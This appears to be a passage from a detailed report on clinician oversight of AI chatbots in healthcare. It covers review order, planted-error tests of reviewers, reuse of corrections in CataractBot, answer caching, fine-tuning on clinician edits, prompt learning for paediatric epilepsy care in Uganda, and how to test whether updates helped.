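Training in the limits of AI, the simplest remedy, does not seem to be enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which physicians had 20 hours of training in AI literacy. When a language model gave them wrong recommendations, their accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points. In an older trial, teaching medical students to question their first impressions also failed to reduce diagnostic errors.

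Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's answer. A doctor who has already written "two weeks" will notice "one week" in the model's draft, and the hospital will have a record of the disagreement. The trial of wrong recommendations supports their reasoning, since advice that clinicians have not yet seen can't influence them. But the trial did not test whether judging first reduces the number of errors reviewers miss, and Amoei and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual.

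The order of answers can also influence the model. In another cited trial, of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. The software should therefore hide the clinician's judgment from the model as well as the model's answer from the clinician. Otherwise, they may agree only because one copied the other.

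Clinicians need more time if they judge a question before seeing the AI's draft. In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors took 52 seconds to write a full answer and 28 to review a draft, and their own answers were worse. To save time, a hospital could ask clinicians to make only the main decision first, such as how long the patient can wait or whether they need to be seen, and only for serious questions. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements between the clinician and the AI to a second clinician. In their hypothetical example, exactly one of the two is wrong in 14% of cases, so at least that share would need a second review.

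Another remedy is to highlight doubtful claims. Semantic entropy, applied to each fact in an answer, could identify the sentence that changes most between attempts, and an automated checker could mark claims that contradict the patient's record. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* tests how well software finds errors but not whether its warnings help clinicians correct more of them. Highlighting can't mark a missing sentence unless the software adds a separate note, and it won't mark an error that the model repeats every time. Reviewers may also read the rest of the answer less carefully.

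Hospitals can also test reviewers by adding known wrong answers to the review queue and recording how many they catch. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, nearly all of the physicians trusted the drafts, though most of them missed the errors, so such tests can reveal a problem that asking clinicians for their opinions would miss. The simulation does not show that regular tests would make reviewers more careful. The tests must use invented patients or copies of old cases so that no one receives the wrong answer. Reviewers should know that the hospital runs such tests and should learn the result soon after each one.

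A few planted errors are not enough to judge one reviewer. Someone who catches 7 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%. Across a whole team, though, a hospital could use planted errors to test whether the other remedies work. It could highlight doubtful claims in a random half of the test cases and compare the catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one-third to one-half, it would need about 270 planted errors, 135 in each half. A team that completes 240 reviews a day and devotes 5% of them to tests would reach that total in 23 working days.

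## Using clinician corrections to improve later answers

If a correction reaches only the patient who asked, a clinician has to make it again when the next patient asks the same thing. Reusing corrections saves that work, but a mistaken correction then reaches many more people.

### Five ways to reuse a correction

Suppose a surgeon corrects a chatbot's advice on how long to wait before washing hair, from three days to two weeks. The hospital can add the new advice to the knowledge base, or store the corrected answer and send it to anyone who asks a matching question. It can also revise the prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads with every message) or train the model further on the corrected text. Finally, it can use the surgeon's verdict to update the confidence signal, which affects which questions the system flags but not how the chatbot answers them.

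| Route | How soon it acts | How to undo it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge-base entry | Overnight in CataractBot | Delete the entry | Answers to any question whose search finds the entry |
| Stored answer | As soon as someone approves it | Delete the answer | Questions that look alike but need different advice |
| Revised prompt | Usually after several cases show the same error | Restore the old prompt | Any answer, because the model always reads the prompt |
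| Further training | Usually days or weeks | Return to the old model, losing every correction from that round | Any answer, with no way to trace the fault to one correction |
| Recalibrated confidence signal | After enough reviews | Restore the old estimates | The choice of questions to flag |

The fast routes also fix only narrow problems. An entry about hair washing won't stop a chatbot from routinely leaving out warning signs. Correcting that takes a new prompt or more training.

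### One CataractBot correction

An attendant asked CataractBot about using a sewing machine after the operation, and the operating doctor replied, "It's better to wait for 1 month". Sachdeva and colleagues checked a random sample of 60 answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to include experts' corrections, and found that it had included the correction properly in all of them.

The senior surgeon reviewed the answer in the evening spreadsheet, changed one month to "around 3 weeks", and approved it for the knowledge base. Later patients would probably read three weeks, but the attendant who asked had received a doctor's answer of one month. The process that Ramjee and colleagues describe has no step for telling the attendant or the operating doctor about the change.

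Over the 24-week deployment, the senior surgeon approved 205 of 290 corrected answers (70.69%), though the journal version of the study gives 73.5%. The journal version also shows that general medical advice was easier to reuse than logistical advice. Excluding cases where the chatbot had said "I don't know", 78 of 112 medical corrections entered the knowledge base, compared with 25 of 62 logistical ones.

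The surgeon approved about half of the 205 answers unchanged. Of the edits to the other half, 79% added information, 13% replaced specific dates, times or staff names with general terms, 8% changed a fact and 7% removed details. Some edits did more than one. The entries were on average 84% longer than the original answers, so one person wrote much of the new text.

That surgeon was also the second-line doctor, so some of the corrections may have had the same person as author and approver.

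### Why approval rose by 19 points

Approval rose from 65.60% of answers in the first four weeks to 84.62% in the last four. This is an increase of 19.02 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. Sachdeva and colleagues write the percentage-point increase as "19.02%".

Some of this rise very likely came from the corrections. The share of "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84 points as the knowledge base grew, and doctors had rejected most such replies to medical questions. But even if experts approved every answer that replaced an "I don't know", those answers would explain only about 8 of the 19 points. The rest would have to come from better answers to questions the chatbot could already answer, or from something else that changed during the study.

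The mix of questions could have changed. Experts approved 53.3% of logistical answers and 84.0% of medical ones. If logistical questions had fallen from 40% to 20% of the total, approval would have risen by about six percentage points without any improvement in the answers. Patients may also have learned which questions the chatbot handled well.

The reviewers could have changed too. In the earlier pilot, one doctor said the answers had improved and added, "I am mostly just saying yes". Either better answers or automation complacency could explain that remark.

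A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. The hospital could have kept a copy of the original knowledge base and answered the later questions with both versions. If the model and prompt were the same, any difference between the two sets of answers would then have come from the new entries.

### How a growing knowledge base goes wrong

Corrections can accumulate without settling a question if the doctors have never agreed on the answer, as happened with advice on hair washing. One doctor approved ten days, another changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the second doctor's correction to the knowledge base. The chatbot then gave some patients "10 days", some "2 weeks" and some "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences.

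Duplicate entries can displace other relevant ones. If all three passages that CataractBot retrieves are about hair washing, GPT-4 won't receive the one about signs of infection. Duplicates also waste the approver's time. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend showing the approver what the knowledge base already contains about a question, and not resubmitting questions that the approver has rejected.

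Clinician corrections can become outdated. Because CataractBot prioritizes corrected answers, an old correction could override a newly revised guideline. A hospital that updates its guidelines therefore has to find and review every correction on the same subject.

An answer written for one patient may be wrong for others. Dates and names that tie it to that patient are easy to spot, but a doctor may also advise a month's rest because of a complication that the text never mentions. Making an answer more general can also remove a condition that matters. When an attendant asked about activities during recovery, the operating doctor said the patient could read if comfortable with their existing glasses. The senior surgeon shortened this to say that patients can resume reading. Dropping the condition is probably harmless here, but it might not be in advice about exercise or medicines.

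A reviewer's error can spread in the same way, as it did when the senior surgeon approved a phone number with an extra digit. In CataractBot, a doctor or coordinator is supposed to check every later answer, so they have repeated chances to notice the mistake. A service that reviews only flagged questions has less protection, because most confidence signals would rate the wrong answer as safe. The answer would be consistent and supported by an approved passage.

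### Partitions, expiry dates, second approval and rollback

Sachdeva and colleagues propose giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base. A patient would then get their own surgeon's advice on washing their hair. For common questions on which doctors differ, the hospital could write a standard answer with a blank for the number of days, and each doctor could fill it in.

Applying each surgeon's corrections only to that surgeon's patients works for differences of preference, but it would also preserve a dangerous mistake if one surgeon made it. It also prevents one surgeon's correction from helping other surgeons' patients. A hospital could limit this separation to a short list of topics on which it accepts more than one answer, and choose a single answer centrally for everything else.

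*Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) describes a related design for clinical guidelines. Each guideline or local protocol forms its own knowledge base, and the hospital ranks them. When two conflict, the system either follows the higher-ranked one or shows the conflict to the clinician. For a patient-facing chatbot, such a conflict would be a good reason to flag the question.

Expiry dates prompt clinicians to review advice that may be outdated. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for doctors and patients that adds a disease to the experts' worklist when too much time has passed since its last expert review. The assistant also records who reviewed the material and when. These reviews would take little time for a service of CataractBot's size. If 205 entries each expired every six months, someone would have to review 410 a year, or about 14 hours of work at two minutes each. But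 an expiry date doesn't help if a guideline changes the week after approval, so a change to a source document should also trigger a review of the entries that depend on it.

A second approval helps only if the second reviewer checks the answer. In the simulation with faulty drafts, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. Two independent reviewers with that miss rate would let through 44% of errors (2/3 × 2/3). A reviewer who can see a colleague's approval may also look less carefully. A hospital could require a second approval only for doses, waiting times, phone numbers and warning signs, and have the second reviewer compare those details with the source.

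The system in *Expertise Is What We Want* saves each update as a separate version that the application can select, so staff can quickly roll back to the previous one. Rollback corrects future answers but does not reach patients who have already acted on a wrong one. The chatbot also has to record which entries it used for each answer so that the hospital can find those patients and send them a correction.

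### When a stored answer fits a new question

Reusing a stored answer gives the patient the approved wording, which avoids the risk that the model will misread a good entry. But it is hard to tell whether a new question is the same as the earlier one. In the version of CataractBot that Ho and Jain demonstrate, a patient who asks about shampoo sees the earlier answer about hair washing and can say whether it answers the question. The patient can judge whether the topic matches, but not whether a medical difference between the two cases changes the advice.

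Matching new questions to stored answers by similarity alone is unsafe. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) tested this method on two sets of general questions. In one test, Shah changed numbers in the source documents after the system had stored its answers, much as a hospital might change "three days" to "two weeks". The system then gave wrong stored answers to 35% of all queries in one set and 51.5% in the other.

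Shah's own system reuses an answer only if it passes four checks: the questions are similar, the search finds mostly the same passages for both, those passages have not changed, and they still support the answer. The share of queries given a wrong stored answer fell to 0% on one set and 1.5% on the other, mainly because the system rarely reused answers. On the second set, it reused an answer for only four of 200 queries, and three of those four answers were wrong.

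In Shah's tests, the check for support accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing the check for changed documents made almost no difference. But by default, the support check only measures the share of important words in the stored answer that also appear in the new passages, and 60% is enough to pass. In a medical answer with ten such words, changing "three" to "two" would still leave a 90% match. A health service should therefore keep the check for changed documents.

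Stricter matching can work when the range of questions is narrow. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports a test with 200 queries about business data. The system reused answers for 47 of the 54 queries where it should have, and for none of the other 146. Matching on similarity alone would have wrongly reused answers for all 146.

Shah's system stored the model's own unchecked answers, so some were wrong from the start. Storing only verified answers removes that problem but limits how often the store can be used. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a store of verified answers to exactly repeated questions gave almost no outdated answers, but it covered only 13% of queries.

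### What training on corrections can teach a model

The simplest way to train on corrections is to use the clinician's final text as the target. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also describes training the model to prefer the edited text to its own draft. Both methods assume that the edit shows what the model should have written from the information it had.

Clinicians' corrections often contain information that the model did not have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an AI tool had drafted from 30,000 medical visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one addition with no support in the model's input. These additions may have been correct, because the clinicians could have examined the patient or seen a test result that the model had not. But a model that learns to produce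 such details without the evidence learns to make them up. CataractBot's coordinators created the same risk whenever they supplied a surgery time that the chatbot could not look up.

The researchers tested this on summaries of hospital stays. Real edits were not publicly available, so they had GPT-5.5 simulate them from summaries that clinicians had written. They trained three small models on the edited text. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

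Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the damage. Nurse practitioners compared summaries, shown in random order, for ten hospital stays. In eight of the ten, the original model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on the filtered edits produced summaries at least as well supported as the original's in nine of the ten. Ten stays is a small sample, but automatic measures on larger test sets showed a similar pattern.

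Filtering out personal preferences was harder. The software that sorted the edits agreed with experts in only 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit was a preference or a general improvement, and the experts were unanimous in only 16. A hospital therefore can't rely on software to decide whether the choice between "10 days" and "2 weeks" is a matter of taste, and should settle such conflicts before training a model on the edits.

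### Prompts that learned from prescriptions in Uganda

Revising a prompt avoids retraining the model, and clinicians can read the revised text. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a method called MANANA on the records of children with epilepsy at two referral centres in Uganda. One set covers 332 patients and 1,040 visits, and the other covers 367 patients and 1,509 visits. The model read the notes from each visit and proposed three combinations of drugs from a list of ten. The researchers counted a proposal as correct if it matched what the doctor had prescribed, ignoring doses.

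The prompt started with no lessons and was revised over 15 rounds, using 150 visits by 50 patients from the first centre. In each round, one copy of the model proposed treatments for a batch of visits. A second copy compared these proposals with the doctors' prescriptions and wrote a possible lesson from each visit. A third copy reviewed the accumulated lessons and revised the prompt, but it could add a lesson only if at least two visits supported it. One lesson was not to increase treatment after a single seizure during a fever.

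The two-visit requirement is relevant to any service that learns from corrections, because it keeps the service from basing a rule on one unusual patient. When the researchers removed it from the main version of MANANA, agreement with the doctors fell by 4 to 9 percentage points in all six comparisons.

With the learned prompts, the share of visits where one of the three proposals was correct was 39 percentage points higher than with the starting prompt at the first centre and 34 points higher at the second, but the starting prompt was a weak baseline. The learned prompts beat DSPy, an existing tool for improving prompts, by only about three points at the first centre and two at the second, where the difference could have been due to chance.

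Each round also left behind a slightly different prompt, and the researchers used disagreement among these prompts as a confidence signal. They kept the five that did best on 20 other patients and had each propose three treatments for every new visit. A treatment earns 0.85 when a prompt lists it first, 0.11 when second and 0.04 when third:

Confidence = Σ weight of prompt × score for the treatment's position

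If the five prompts have equal weight, and four list a drug first while the fifth lists it second, the drug's confidence score is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.70. The score can exceed 0.85 only if a prompt lists the same drug more than once, for example at different doses. The score therefore also reflects how much each prompt's proposals vary.

The table shows how often the treatment with the highest confidence matched the doctor's choice. The third row is calculated from the others.

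| Visits | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Least confident half | 50% | 55% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

The signal clearly separated easy visits from hard ones, even at a centre whose records were not used in training. But many of the easy visits were probably ones where the doctor changed nothing. At the first centre, doctors kept the same drugs at 85.1% of second and third visits. Copying the previous prescription would have matched all of those with one guess, while MANANA, with three guesses, matched 82% to 90% of later visits, depending on the analysis. When the doctor did change the drugs, which is when a less experienced clinician would most need help, one of MANANA's three proposals was correct in only 39.0% of visits at the first centre and 55.6% at the second.

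Agreement with a doctor also does not show that the treatment was best. Prescriptions in these clinics depend partly on which drugs are in stock and what families can afford, and those limits may end up in the prompts as if they were medical advice. The study used past records, and the researchers reported results at several cut-offs on the test data instead of fixing one in advance. They suggest the system could handle the half of cases where it is most confident without specialist review, but they say any real use would need a clinician to oversee every recommendation.

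Learned prompts may still work after a change of model. When the researchers gave a smaller model the lessons learned by the larger one, it did better than with its own lessons in five of six comparisons.

### Keeping the confidence signal up to date

Each review also shows whether an answer at a given confidence level was right, but the system gets no such verdict on unreviewed answers. The hospital can use these verdicts to recalibrate the signal, but they apply to the chatbot as it was when it gave the answers. If a new entry fixes the advice on hair washing, the old errors will make the system flag good answers for a while, which only wastes time. A wrong entry is more serious, because earlier correct answers will make the system more likely to send out bad ones without review.

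The hospital should record the version of the knowledge base, prompt and model with each clinician's verdict, and give less weight to verdicts from before a relevant change. It can also send clinicians the first few answers that use a new knowledge base entry, however confident the chatbot is. If the entry is wrong and each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing, at least one of eight independent reviewers would notice 96% of the time.

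### A sound test of improvement

To find out whether corrections have helped, a hospital can compare the old and new chatbots' answers to the same questions, which must be ones that nobody used to make the changes. Before CataractBot's launch, a doctor and a coordinator collected 153 questions from patients and graded GPT-4's answers to them. The team used the results to improve the prompt and documents, and repeated the process three times. This was a sensible way to build the chatbot, but it meant the questions could no longer serve as an independent test. *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses* (2026) describes a system that revises its prompt using experts' corrections in traditional Chinese medicine. The study used 80 cases for learning and kept 153 others for validation.

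The test set should include new wordings of questions that clinicians have corrected, to check whether the chatbot applies the correction to them too. It should also include similar questions with different answers, such as one about washing the face when the corrected question was about washing the hair, and questions on unrelated topics, whose answers should not change.

Raters should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which version of the chatbot produced each one. They should not be the doctors whose corrections the chatbot learned from, because those doctors may prefer answers that repeat their own advice. At least two people should rate each answer. If the hospital accepts more than one answer to a question, it should tell the raters in advance.

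The average score can hide new errors. Suppose the old version answers 240 of 300 questions correctly and the new one 255. The update may have fixed 15 answers and broken none, or fixed 40 and broken 25. In the second case, the gain could plausibly be due to chance, and even if it is real, 25 questions that used to get correct answers now get wrong ones. The hospital should read every answer that changed from right to wrong, and reject the update if any of them could cause serious harm. Even if all 240 correct answers stay correct, the update could still break up to about 1.2% of the answers the old version gets right.

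Human rating is slow. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated 888 chatbot answers, and even with only one physician per answer, the companies had updated the chatbots before the ratings were finished. A hospital can save time by rating only the answers whose advice has changed. If 60 of the 300 have changed, two raters who spend 30 seconds on each version, old and new, would need about two hours between them. This is practical for a new prompt or model but not for a knowledge base that changes every night. For nightly updates, software could compare the new answers with the approved ones and hold back any entry that changes a dose, a waiting time or a warning until a clinician has checked it.
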